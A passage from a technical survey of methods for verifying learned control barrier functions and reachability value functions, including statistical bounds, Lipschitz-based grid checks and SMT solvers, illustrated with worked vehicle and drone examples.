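Lin and Bansal obtained a much larger set by accepting some failures. When they allowed none, they could assure 99.999% safety on a set covering 0.56 of the state space. When they allowed some, the set grew to 0.81 of the state space and the assured safety fell to 99.974%. They describe this as a small decrease in safety, but the volume that may fail grew nearly 40-fold, while the safe volume grew by 45%. The larger set also cannot receive an exact guarantee, because they have seen the learned controller crash from states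 inside it.

Extra simulation helps the newer method more. If the failure rate stays the same, a larger N brings ε closer to that rate, so a larger set can meet a given target. In the older method, more samples reveal more failures, so the set has to shrink.

*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) applies the same correction to learned functions that serve as CBFs. It subtracts δ from the function, which leaves all gradients unchanged and gives a shifted safe set with the stated probability. Keeping the gradients is convenient for a filter, but it also preserves any errors in them, so the correction can make the set safe without making the function a CBF. After a shift of 2 m, a switching filter on the flawed car candidate brakes early enough at every speed. A quadratic-program filter still has no solution at the new boundary between 19 and 20 m/s, because the value there falls at a rate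 of 10 m/s even under full braking.

### Why the conformal and scenario methods agree

Lin and Bansal derive their bound in two ways, from scenario optimisation and from conformal prediction, and prove that the two are equivalent.

Split conformal prediction gives error bars for any black-box model. It needs n calibration points that were not used in training and a score that is higher when the model does worse on a point. The threshold q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest calibration score. A new point from the same distribution has a score of at most q with probability at least 1 − α, because its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores.

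Scenario optimisation replaces a constraint on infinitely many cases with the same constraint on a random sample. Here the task is to find the smallest number g that a random score rarely exceeds. The sampled version discards the k largest scores and takes the smallest g that is at least as large as all the rest. This g is the largest remaining score, which has rank n − k. The proof sets k = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1, so the rank is ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and g equals q. The binomial sum comes from Campi and Garatti's 2011 theorem on sampled problems with discarded constraints.

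In conformal theory, the same result takes the form of a distribution. The share of points that score at most q varies with the calibration sample and follows a Beta distribution with parameters n − k and k + 1. Its cumulative probabilities are the same binomial sums. To apply this to safety, Lin and Bansal use the negative of a run's lowest margin as its score and set α = (k + 1)/(N + 1). Then q is the highest score among the successful runs. It is below zero, so any run that scores at most q is safe.

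A "conformal guarantee" for a fixed safe set is therefore no stronger than a bound computed from the number of failures. It can be weaker if an author quotes only the average version, in which a new run succeeds with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1), averaged over all the calibration samples one might have drawn. After 19 runs without a failure, the average version gives 95%, while the binomial bound at 95% confidence gives 85%. With millions of runs, the difference is negligible.

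### Retraining on simulated outcomes

The bound does not help if the learned function ranks states badly. If failing states have some of the highest learned values, no level separates them from the rest. Lin and Bansal deal with this by retraining the network to predict the simulated margin of its own controller. They give errors on the cautious side a weight of only 0.001 in the loss, so that training concentrates on states whose value is too high. They then compare versions of the network by the highest value each assigns to a failing state in a validation set, and keep the version where that value is lowest.

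They tested the method at β = 10⁻¹⁶ with a target of at most one failing state in 10,000. For the three cars, the volume rose only slightly, from 0.782 to 0.800. For a rocket with six state variables that has to reach a landing zone, it rose from 0.334 to 0.366. Many of the recovered states lay on trajectories that leave the region where DeepReach had trained. The learned values there were wrong, but their order was good enough to produce a working controller.

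The largest difference came when the rocket also had to avoid no-go zones to the left of the landing zone and below its altitude. The original function met the target on zero volume, and the retrained one met it on a volume of 0.19. Retraining changed only the estimate of which states are safe, since the simulated runs use the original controller. Because the new function predicts what that controller will do, it no longer approximates the solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation. A filter that uses the new function therefore needs the original controller as its fallback.

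### Certificates learned from sampled trajectories

The binomial bound requires test data kept out of training. If trajectories are hard to collect, one would rather train on all of them. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) does this for systems without a control input, using only recorded trajectories.

Their barrier function B has the opposite sign from h. It must be at most zero on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones. Along each trajectory, it must also rise more slowly than

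(lowest B on unsafe states − highest B on starting states) / T,

where T is the time horizon. B then cannot climb from a starting value to an unsafe one before time runs out.

The guarantee relies on a compression set, a subset of the data that would have produced the same network on its own. If 5 of 1,000 trajectories determine the result, the other 995 had no influence on it and can serve as test data. The training algorithm keeps a list of the influential trajectories. It adds a trajectory when its loss is at least as high as any on the list and its gradient pulls the weights in the opposite direction. It also adds any trajectories it discards to reach a lower loss. A shorter final list gives a smaller ε.

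A recorded trajectory has gaps between its time stamps, and B could violate the condition in a gap. Rickard and colleagues therefore tighten the condition by a margin proportional to the longest gap. The margin also depends on how fast the system can move and on Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function can change per unit of distance. The conditions on starting and unsafe states don't involve the dynamics, and the training program checks them on a dense grid of points.

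For a jet-engine model with two state variables, Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories and obtained ε = 1.5% at 99% confidence after about six minutes of computing. A competing method needed 257,149 pairs of successive states and 85 minutes, but it gave the stronger guarantee, at the same confidence, that the conditions always hold. On a system with four state variables, the competing method would need at least 10¹⁹ samples and even then would reach practically no confidence. Rickard and colleagues used 100 trajectories on that system and obtained ε = 21% at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁵.

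A bound of 21% is weak, since more than one in five new trajectories might still violate the conditions. Simply testing a hundred new trajectories and finding that all of them avoid the unsafe set would bound the unsafe share at 11% with the same confidence, without training a network. For the jet engine, a thousand safe trajectories give a bound of 0.5%, compared with 1.5% from the certificate. So if the only aim is to bound how often a fixed system fails within a fixed time, the certificate adds little. Rickard and colleagues consider such certificates useful in themselves, as a proxy for safety, and as a possible route to controller design.

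### Conformal margins for neural CBFs

For neural CBFs, researchers usually check the barrier conditions at sampled states instead of simulating runs. *CP-NCBF* (Tayal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) scores each sampled state by the network's largest violation among the condition for safe states, the condition for unsafe states and the derivative condition. The conformal quantile of these scores is a level that all but a small share of states stay below. If the quantile is positive, they retrain the network, requiring it to satisfy the conditions by that margin. The cycle ends when the quantile is no longer positive or after a maximum number of rounds.

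The experiments used a ground vehicle with three state variables, a flying vehicle with six and a four-legged robot with eight. For the ground vehicle, a network without the correction accepted some states in the unsafe region, but the corrected network, with a 99.9% guarantee, did not. Its safe set was also larger than that of an earlier method that covers the state space with a grid and relies on Lipschitz constants. That method is feasible only up to about five dimensions, so it could not be compared on the two larger systems. For the flying vehicle, raising the guarantee from 99.5% to 99.9% shrank the safe set.

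*CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) uses a separate margin for each of the three conditions. This is sensible because a value of h and a rate of change have different units, and the larger one would dominate a single maximum. The network learns from expert demonstrations on a point mass and a simple steered vehicle. The conditions apply only within a small distance of the demonstrated states and in a surrounding layer labeled unsafe, so the guarantee does not cover the rest of the state space.

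In both methods, the bound applies only to the network that was tested. Each retraining produces a new network, so the final network has to be tested on fresh states. If the process stops at the first passed test, the total risk is up to β times the number of rounds.

A more serious difficulty is that the share of states that violate the conditions does not limit the share of runs that fail. The two need not agree, although Tayal and colleagues treat them as the same level of safety and the failure rates in their simulations were close to the guarantee. Take the car with speeds up to 40 m/s and distances up to 200 m, and the candidate that is exact up to 19 m/s and 2 m too high from 20 m/s upward. With α(h) = 10h, the CBF inequality fails on 0.0125% of all states, accepted and rejected. False safe states make up 0.51% of the same total, about 40 times as much, because every faster car brakes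 through the band of speeds where the inequality fails. Conformal bounds on the residual of a value function have the same gap, and need a further argument before they support any conclusion about crashes.

### The case for statistical guarantees

Sampling requires almost no assumptions about the system. The learned function can have any architecture, and the dynamics can be a simulator without written equations. Hybrid dynamics, lookup tables and contact between a foot and the ground cause no special difficulty. Simulated runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel. A larger network makes each run slower but doesn't change the number of runs needed.

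Feng and colleagues applied Lin and Bansal's method at ε = 10⁻³ to systems with up to 40 state variables and compared training methods by the volume that passed. For a drone that moves only up and down, the safe volume is 26.2% by exact computation. The volume that passed was 24.6% with their own function and zero with plain DeepReach. For the quadrotor, the figures were 93.7% and 71.3%. For the 40-dimensional system, they recovered 97.1% of the true set, against 38.2% for DeepReach. The test thus exposed poor functions even for systems too large to solve on a grid.

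Engineers who accept failure rates for sensors and brakes may reasonably accept one for a safety filter, as long as the sampled states resemble those in operation and the rate is low enough for the number of hours the system will run.

### A share of states is not a probability of accidents

The bound holds for the distribution that generated the samples, which is usually uniform over a box, but vehicles do not visit states uniformly. Of all the states that the flawed car candidate accepts, 0.14% are false safe states, but between 19 and 20 m/s the share is 7.7%. A car that always drives at those speeds therefore faces more than 50 times the risk estimated from the test. In general, if some states are up to M times as likely in operation as in the test, the failing share can be up to M times as large.

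The test also assumes a particular policy. In Lin and Bansal's procedure the safe controller acts from the first moment, but in a filter it acts only after the main controller has brought the system to the edge of the accepted set. If the car holds its speed until a switching filter intervenes, every accepted start above 19 m/s ends in a crash, and the failing share rises from 0.14% to 1.8%. A main controller that tends to accelerate would raise that share further.

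Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, ran into this problem on a simulated highway task with ten state variables, in which a car must overtake one vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. They used reinforcement learning to train five value functions that differed only in their random starting weights. For each, they measured how much it overestimated the outcome of its own safe policy, and set the filter to intervene earlier by the conformal quantile of that error.

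The calibration states came from a filter that intervened at a learned value of zero. Changing that threshold changes which states the car visits, so the calibration sample no longer represents them and the conformal theorem no longer applies. In 50 trials with α = 0.06, the main controller alone crashed or left the road 46% of the time. The five filters reduced this to between 2% and 22%, and the worst of them had the largest correction. Tabbara and colleagues suggest two reasons why more caution did not reliably reduce failures: the number of trials was small, and early intervention hands control to the safe policy far from any obstacle, in states that were rare in its training.

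Their remedy is a second test, in which they fix the complete filter, including its thresholds, run it with the main controller from fresh start states, and apply the Beta distribution to the number of failures. This removes the mismatch, so it is a better test for deploying a learned filter than one of the value function alone. The result holds only for that main controller and that distribution of start states. A new test is needed after a software update to either controller, unless testing continues while the system operates.

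The results also cover only a limited time. Feng and colleagues verified their functions over horizons of 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. They note that safe sets often stop changing after a short time, so a longer horizon would give the same answer. The braking car is an exception, because at high speed a one-second test covers only the first part of its stopping distance. One-second results can't be combined to cover a longer period either, because the state at the end of a run is not a fresh random draw. The racing car also completed 30 runs of 25 seconds without crashing. These runs are closer to real use, but on their own they only show, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about one run in ten fails. Even a failure rate of one in a thousand gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in a thousand independent uses.

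The bound is least informative when an adversary or an optimiser drives the system towards failing states. Lin and Bansal, and Feng and colleagues, leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Simulating those disturbances requires an optimal opponent in each run, and a weaker one makes the failure count too low. Hsu and colleagues' exhaustive search over defender moves showed how large that error can be. An adversary who can choose the starting state needs only one of the 731 collisions, however low the average failure rate is. A controller trained to maximise reward can have the same effect if the shortest route passes through a state that the filter wrongly accepts. Excluding such states requires information about the points between the samples, such as a limit on how fast the function can change.

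## Extending a sampled check to every state with Lipschitz constants

A check at sampled states can miss a bad state between two samples only if the certificate condition goes from passing to failing and back between them. If the condition cannot change that fast, passing the check at the samples proves that the condition holds at every state. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast a function can change, because the function's values at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey, describes this approach as a common way to get a deterministic guarantee, and a convenient one because it works for any Lipschitz-continuous condition.

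### The covering argument and its price

Write c(x) for the quantity that a certificate condition requires to be non-negative. Suppose that c has Lipschitz constant L, that c is at least m at every point of a grid, and that every state x in the region lies within a distance m/L of some grid point y. Then

c(x) ≥ c(y) − L · (distance from x to y) ≥ m − L · (m/L) = 0.

Since x was arbitrary, the condition holds at every state. If c is negative anywhere, the nearest grid point has a value below m, so the check fails there even if no grid point is a counterexample.

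The number of grid points grows exponentially with dimension. If L = 10, m = 0.1, the region is a unit cube and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, each grid point covers a small cube with sides of 0.02. The grid therefore needs 50 points per axis, or 50ⁿ in n dimensions, which is 2,500 points in two dimensions, about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ in six and 2 × 10¹⁵ in nine. A computer that checks a billion points per second would take 16 seconds in six dimensions, 23 days in nine and about 7,700 years in twelve. For comparison, Lin and Bansal's statistical test of their nine-variable problem used 3.7 million simulated runs.

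The number of grid points depends on L and m only through the ratio L/m. Doubling L or halving m doubles the number of points per axis, which multiplies the total by 512 in nine dimensions. With Euclidean distance, the spacing must also shrink by a factor of √n, which makes the grid almost 20,000 times larger in nine dimensions.

Requiring a margin m also excludes some valid certificates. For the car's true certificate, h = d − v²/10, full braking can only keep h constant, so the CBF inequality holds with zero margin on the boundary and no grid is fine enough to verify it. The same problem affects any exact infinite-horizon value function, which also stays constant under the best control while the worst moment is still ahead.

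A designer can create a margin by giving up part of the safe set. The function h = d − v²/10 − v/10 requires 2 m more distance at 20 m/s, and it rises by 0.5 per second under full braking. With α(h) = h, the larger of −h and h + 0.5 must be positive everywhere in the box. This quantity has a minimum of 0.25 and a Lipschitz constant of 5.1, so about 104,000 grid points are enough to prove the condition. If the designer gives up only 20 cm at 20 m/s, the margin is ten times smaller and the proof needs about 10 million points.

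### Where the constant comes from

A neural network alternates weight matrices with activation functions, and common activations such as ReLU and tanh never have a slope above one. The simplest bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is therefore the product of the matrices' spectral norms. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This bound is easy to compute but often loose, because the layers rarely all stretch their inputs by the largest factor at once. For example, a network that computes 10 max(0, z) − 9 max(0, z) never changes faster than z does, but the product of its norms is about 19. In six dimensions, a bound 19 times too large means checking about 47 million times as many grid points as necessary.

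Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, gives tighter bounds. A method of this kind that Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019 bounds all the layers together, using limits on the slopes of the activations, but it takes more computation. Bounding the rate of change separately in each part of the region also helps. For the car, L is 5.1 at 20 m/s but only 1.1 near standstill, so the grid can be much coarser at low speeds.

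A bound on the network alone is not enough, because the certificate condition also involves the dynamics and the controller. In discrete time, the condition compares the barrier function at the current state with its value at the next one. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) gives the margin that the grid points then need as

τ · L_B · (1 + L_f (1 + L_π)),

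where τ is the largest distance from a state to a grid point and L_B, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the barrier function, the dynamics and the policy. Moving the state by τ changes the action by at most L_π τ, and the two changes together move the next state by at most L_f (1 + L_π) τ. With L_B = 2, L_f = 1.5 and L_π = 4, the constant for the whole condition is 17, although the barrier function's own constant is only 2.

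Continuous time is harder, because the CBF inequality contains the gradient ∇h. The rate at which ∇h·f can change is at most

The time derivative of the barrier function h along the system's trajectories has a Lipschitz constant of at most (bound on the curvature of h) × (top speed of the state) + (bound on ∇h) × (Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under the controller).

A ReLU network's gradient jumps, so its curvature has no finite bound. The covering argument therefore needs smooth activations such as tanh, or a discrete-time condition that contains no gradient.

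### Constants estimated from samples

A proven L may be hard to obtain if the formula for the dynamics is unknown or the controller solves an optimisation problem at every step. Sampling many pairs of states and taking the largest ratio of the change in the function to the distance between the states gives only a lower bound on L, and the covering argument needs an upper bound.

Suppose c equals 0.1 everywhere except for a dip to −0.1 within 0.001 of a single point. Its true Lipschitz constant is at least 200. Samples that miss the dip give an estimate of zero, and with L = 0 a single grid point outside the dip would appear to prove the condition everywhere. The estimate and the grid tend to fail together because a narrow violation is also steep, and the random pairs used to estimate L rarely land in it.

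*Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) computes a barrier function for an unknown random system from recorded pairs of successive states, and its theorem requires an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant. For quadratic barrier functions, the paper derives a bound from the matrix that defines the function, but this bound depends on the size of the matrix, which is itself calculated using the bound. As an alternative, the paper suggests estimating the constant with extreme value theory, which fits a distribution to the largest ratios in repeated samples and extrapolates to their limit. The largest sampled ratio underestimates the constant, and the extrapolation corrects part of this error, but it assumes that the sampled ratios reflect the shape of the distribution's tail. A certificate that relies on this estimate is a statistical claim,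 even if every later step is exact.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, state that certifying a region requires reliable knowledge of the dynamics. If the model is approximate but its error has a known bound, they treat the error as a disturbance and prove the condition for the worst case. The guarantee is deterministic if the bound is certain, and probabilistic if the bound holds only with some confidence.

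### Training for a small constant and a wide margin

Since L/m determines the size of the grid, training can try to keep this ratio low. Limiting L alone doesn't help, because dividing h by ten divides both its Lipschitz constant and the margin by ten. Wei and colleagues warn that the apparent speed-up from rescaling is only a loss of relative precision, and that a very flat function is harder to train.

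Some methods build a limit on the Lipschitz constant into the network. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, and a fixed factor then sets the constant for the whole network. More elaborate designs, such as sandwich layers, obey the same limit but can represent more functions. On an inverted pendulum, the verified region covered 60% of the state space with spectral normalisation and 74% with sandwich layers. With this limit, the curvature bound also grows only in proportion to the number of layers, much more slowly than in an unconstrained network.

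These networks represent Lyapunov functions, which decrease along every trajectory and so prove that the system settles near a target state. The decrease condition has almost the same form as the CBF inequality, and the training loss enforces it with a margin, as in neural CBF training. Wei and colleagues advise starting with a large margin and gradually reducing it.

Zhao and colleagues saw the effect of such a margin in their barrier experiments. In one example, networks trained with three of the four margins in the loss set to zero failed formal verification. Verification succeeded after they raised one of these margins to 0.01 and fine-tuned the networks. But a larger margin slows training, and they found that it does not always make verification easier.

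*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) removes samples from the loss. The method divides the state space into cells and computes guaranteed bounds on the network over each cell, using techniques related to the layer-by-layer bounds of later verifiers. The loss measures how badly these bounds violate the certificate conditions, so a loss of zero proves that the conditions hold in every cell.

### Fewer samples away from the boundary

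Most points in a uniform grid lie where the condition holds easily. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) showed how much sparser the samples can be deep inside the safe set, where h can fall a long way in one step without becoming negative.

They test a strict condition at the samples and prove a weaker one everywhere. At every sample, with decay rate a and margin δ, the test is

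h(next state) ≥ (1 − a) h(x) + δ.

The conclusion for all states is h(next state) ≥ (1 − b) h(x), where b is at least a and at most 1. (In the paper safe states have negative h; the signs here follow the usual convention.) The gap between the two conditions provides extra slack of (b − a) h(x), which grows with distance from the boundary. Mulagaleti and Del Prete divide the safe set into layers according to the value of h. The covering argument then holds if every state in a layer lies within

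(δ + (b − a) h) / (L_h (L_f + 1 − b))

of a sample in that layer, where h is the lowest value in the layer and L_h and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of h and of the dynamics under the controller. With b = a, the slack disappears and all layers need the same spacing. With b = 1, the result is plain invariance and the grid can be coarsest.

They tested the method on an oscillator with two state variables, which has to stay outside a small disc and inside a larger circle. The barrier network has two layers of ten tanh units, and a second network with ten units determines the control. Both were small enough to train on 20,000 samples. With a = 0.2, b = 0.4 and δ = 0.01, the formula allows a distance of about 0.003 near the boundary and 0.04 in the innermost layer. The number of samples fell by a factor of 10 to 19:

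| Decay rate b | Samples with one spacing | Samples with layers | Number of layers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2,788,210 | 273,676 | 32 | 15.1 s |
| 0.6 | 2,294,426 | 139,697 | 20 | 9.7 s |
| 0.8 | 2,064,837 | 111,581 | 11 | 5.7 s |

Using more layers takes more time because the program samples each layer by drawing points from a larger set and discarding those outside the layer. A margin at the samples also makes a slightly smaller set invariant, so the program can skip the thin outermost layer, where samples would have to be densest.

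The experiment falls short of a proof because Mulagaleti and Del Prete estimated L_f = 1.43 from sampled pairs of states, which they acknowledge gives a lower bound. If the true constant is higher, the samples are too far apart. Their version with random samples holds with a chosen confidence, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The only example is two-dimensional, so it is unclear how much the layers would save on a larger system.

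### A value function with a known Lipschitz constant

A further problem is that some reachability value functions have no Lipschitz constant. When the system must also reach a target, two neighbouring states can have very different outcomes if the system eventually reaches the target from one but never from the other.

Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, give a one-dimensional example. The state x grows by 1% per step, while a control and a weaker disturbance push it in opposite directions. The target is x < −1, and x must stay above −2. From just below x = 0.5, the control slowly moves the system to the target despite the disturbance, but from 0.5 upward the disturbance can always keep it from getting there. The usual value function therefore jumps from about 0.5 to −1.5 as x increases to 0.5.

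Li and colleagues remove the jump by discounting each margin according to when it occurs. Let r be positive inside the target and l be the safety margin. For a run that reaches the target at step t, the score is

min { γᵗ r(xₜ), lowest over s ≤ t of γˢ l(xₛ) },

with γ between 0 and 1. The value function is the best score that the controller can achieve against the worst disturbance. The positive weights leave every sign unchanged, so the exact function identifies the correct set for every γ, without the bias of the discounted update of Fisac and colleagues.

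The discount also limits how fast the value can change between states. If the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L_f, the distance between two runs with the same controls and disturbances grows by a factor of at most L_f per step, or L_fᵗ after t steps. The discount scales the effect of that distance by γᵗ. If γ L_f < 1, the combined effect shrinks over time, and the Lipschitz constant of the value function is at most the larger of the constants of r and l. In the example L_f is 1.01, so any γ below 0.990 works. *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already proved the same condition for an earlier version of this function.

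A low γ can make the learned set too small. If L_f is 1.5, γ must be below 0.67, and a success 20 steps ahead then has a weight of at most 0.0003. A small training error can turn a value this small negative. Li and colleagues used γ = 0.95 in their experiments.

The Lipschitz constant of the exact function is no guarantee for the network that approximates it, so they verify the outcome of the learned policy instead. They take a starting state, simulate the policy without disturbances and record its controls. For any other start within a distance ε, the same controls lead to a state that after t steps is at most

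L_fᵗ ε + (1 + L_f + … + L_fᵗ⁻¹) L_w ε_w

away from the simulated one, where ε_w limits the disturbance and L_w is the constant of the dynamics with respect to it. If r and l remain positive after subtracting their largest possible change over that distance, every state in the ball of radius ε can reach the target safely. This is the covering argument with whole trajectories in place of points, and it holds however inaccurate the learned value function is.

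The allowance grows quickly. Even without disturbances, an L_f of 1.1 turns an initial distance of 0.1 into 0.42 after 15 steps and 1.7 after 30. Li and colleagues therefore also use second-order cone programming, another form of convex optimisation. This second method encloses the possible states between linear bounds on the dynamics and finds the worst margin inside that enclosure. It takes longer but can certify more states.

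They tested both methods on a drone race with 12 state variables, in which one drone overtakes another, and on a highway simulation with 10. The policy succeeded from 88.9% of random starts in the learned set in the race and 99.2% on the highway. It always succeeded from the set certified by cone programming. They also flew real drones from 50 certified starts. The drone overtook successfully from every start after they excluded a few crashes, which they attributed to weak batteries and tracking system failures.

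Each calculation certifies a ball of radius 0.1, and the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. Covering a whole region with these balls takes as much computation as using any other grid. A unit cube in 12 dimensions would require about 10¹⁵ balls. But while a drone is flying, the program only has to check the ball around its current state, which it can do ten times per second.

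### Is dense sampling prohibitive?

Researchers who use other verification methods often dismiss Lipschitz proofs because they need a dense grid of samples. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for ReLU networks, calls this sampling "computationally prohibitive". Calculation supports this claim for a uniform grid with a single global Lipschitz constant when there are more than about six state variables.

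The main way to reduce the number of points checked is to refine the grid only where necessary. A branch-and-bound program starts with one large box, evaluates the condition at its centre and subtracts L times the distance to the farthest corner. If the result is non-negative, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise the program splits the box in two and repeats the test on each half. In the car example with the 2 m allowance, this would take very roughly a thousand boxes instead of 104,000 grid points, because only the region near the boundary needs small boxes. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses boxes of different sizes in this way to check neural CBFs during training.

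Adaptive boxes save less in high dimensions. The boundary of a nine-dimensional set has eight dimensions, and covering it with 50 boxes per axis still takes about 4 × 10¹³ boxes.

Wei and colleagues reduce the number of boxes further by also computing the slope of the condition at the centre of each box, which leaves only the curvature uncertain. The error then shrinks with the square of the box size instead of in proportion to it, which halves the exponent in the worst-case count. On a six-dimensional unit cube, with the Lipschitz constant and the curvature bound both equal to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, their formulas give 2 × 10¹⁴ boxes without the slope and 2 × 10⁸ with it.

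The experiments show a similar contrast. For a pendulum with two state variables, the plain bound was faster. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, the plain bound failed to finish in four hours, while the improved bounds proved the decrease condition in 13 seconds. For a robot arm with eight state variables, the plain bound timed out after 12 hours, while the improved one took 9.5 hours. The program reports success once it has computed the lowest value to within a preset tolerance, so a violation smaller than the tolerance can pass.

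Some systems can be checked without Lipschitz constants because they are monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers a later state. The braking car is monotone if one measures its closeness to the wall instead of its distance. If it can stop from 20 m/s at 40 m, it can also stop from any lower speed at any greater distance, so one simulation covers all those states. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) prove in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* that every safe monotone system has a monotone barrier function, provided that raising an unsafe state never makes it safe. Their program then only has to check the corners of cells along a boundary. Under mild assumptions about the cells, the number of simulator queries grows in proportion to the number of state variables, and they certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables.

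Many robots are not monotone. A vehicle that steers away from an obstacle on its left moves closer to one on its right, so no single direction is always safer. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But the embedding tracks upper and lower limits on the state, and these can drift so far apart that the proof fails even when the original system is safe.

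## Checking the conditions with SMT solvers

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver works directly on the formula for the certificate condition, so it needs neither samples nor a Lipschitz constant. But it needs explicit formulas for the network, the dynamics and the controller, so it can't be used with black-box simulators.

### Verification as a search

A solver looks for a single solution, so researchers give it the opposite of what they want to prove. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, start from three conditions for a system whose controller is already fixed. The function h must be non-negative on a set of starting states, negative on the unsafe states, and not decreasing wherever h = 0. (Their barrier function has the opposite sign from h.) The query joins the negations of these conditions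 with "or". It asks for a state x such that

To check a candidate barrier function h, an SMT solver searches for a state x that violates at least one of the barrier conditions. Such a state satisfies the formula (x is a starting state and h(x) < 0) or (x is unsafe and h(x) ≥ 0) or (h(x) = 0 and dh/dt < 0).

Any solution is a counterexample, meaning a state that violates at least one of the three conditions. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such state exists and all three conditions hold throughout the region. This counts as a proof because a sound solver never returns "unsatisfiable" when a solution exists.

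Take the flawed braking candidate, d − v²/10 + 2 max(0, v − 19), with the car braking fully and starting at least 45 m from the wall. The first two clauses have no solution, since h is at least 7 on the starting states and negative wherever d is negative. For the third clause, the ReLU unit becomes two cases, with r for its output and s for its slope:

(v ≤ 19 and r = 0 and s = 0) or (v > 19 and r = v − 19 and s = 1),
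d − v²/10 + 2r = 0,
−v − 5(2s − v/5) < 0.

The last line simplifies to −10s < 0, which is false in the first case and true in the second. Every boundary state above 19 m/s is therefore a solution, and the solver may return any of them, such as d = 37.025 and v = 19.5. These solutions form a curve with no area, so uniform random draws would almost never land on it. A sampled check of this clause has to widen the boundary into a band.

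Proving that the conditions hold establishes safety only if the conditions imply safety. Peruffo and colleagues allow dh/dt = 0 at the boundary, which is not enough where the gradient of h is zero. Suppose that x grows at a constant rate of 1, starts at −1 and is unsafe at 1, and let h = −x³. The only boundary point is x = 0, where dh/dt = −3x² = 0, so all three conditions hold and the query is unsatisfiable, yet x still reaches 1. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2025), in *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models*, rule out this case by requiring h to increase strictly at the boundary (again in the sign used here). The stricter condition also rejects the car's true certificate, because full braking only keeps h constant.

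### Exact algebra and interval splitting

Z3, a solver from Microsoft, decides polynomial formulas exactly, whether its answer is "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". The classical exact method divides the space into finitely many cells in which no polynomial in the formula changes sign, so testing one point per cell is enough to decide whether the formula can be satisfied. But the number of cells can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, and according to Peruffo and colleagues Z3 cannot handle formulas that are not polynomial. This excludes formulas containing tanh networks or the sine of a vehicle's heading.

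dReal handles such functions by computing with intervals. In the car example, consider all speeds from 0 to 10 m/s and distances from 20 to 50 m. There v²/10 lies between 0 and 10, so h lies between 10 and 50. The boundary cannot pass through this box, and the solver discards it in one step. Where the bounds do not settle the matter, the solver cuts off any part of the box that cannot contain a solution, or splits the box and repeats the calculation on each half. If it discards every box, the formula is unsatisfiable. The procedure resembles the adaptive boxes used with Lipschitz constants, except that the bounds come directly from the formula.

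Edwards and colleagues give a small network that one can check by hand. It has one input and two tanh neurons:

g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 3/2.

The query is whether g is negative for some x ≥ 0. For x > 1, the first term is above −1 and the second is at least 0, so g is above 0.5. For x between 0 and 1, adding the lowest values of the two terms gives a lower bound of −0.79, although the true minimum is 0.18. The bound is loose because the first term is lowest at x = 1 and the second at x = 0. Splitting the interval from 0 to 1 at 1/4 and 1/2 gives lower bounds of 0.12, 0.36 and 0.11, so g is never negative and the query is unsatisfiable. The proof used four intervals for two neurons and one input.

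### What dReal's answers mean

No algorithm can decide every formula over the real numbers that contains the sine function. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, therefore defined a weaker task that a numerical solver can always complete. The user chooses a small positive number δ, and the solver returns one of two answers:

- "unsatisfiable", which means that the formula has no solution;
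- "δ-satisfiable", which means that a slightly weakened formula has one.

The weakened version of x = 0 is |x| ≤ δ, and inequalities get the same tolerance. If both answers are correct, the solver may return either. A solver is δ-complete if it always finishes with an answer that is correct in this sense.

Gao and colleagues prove that the weaker task is decidable when every variable has a bounded range. Their proof uses the same kind of covering argument as a Lipschitz check, with a grid spacing that depends on δ. They also show that interval splitting is δ-complete if it never discards a true solution and meets two other requirements. For formulas built from polynomials, exponentials and sines, the task is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

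This error is safe for certificates, because "unsatisfiable" is a proof and only a reported violation may be spurious. Under full braking, the car's true certificate has dh/dt exactly zero. The violation condition dh/dt < 0 is then false, but with no margin, so dReal may report a violation for any δ. The more cautious function d − v²/10 − v/10 rises at 0.5 per second, so "unsatisfiable" is the only correct answer for the boundary clause when δ is below 0.5. Peruffo and colleagues set δ to 10⁻⁶, so a candidate needs only a tiny margin to pass, although a smaller margin generally means more splitting.

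Gao and colleagues argue that near-violations still deserve a warning, since a system that becomes unsafe under a tiny perturbation is hardly safe. Their argument is reasonable for the car, because the slightest loss of braking power would invalidate the true certificate.

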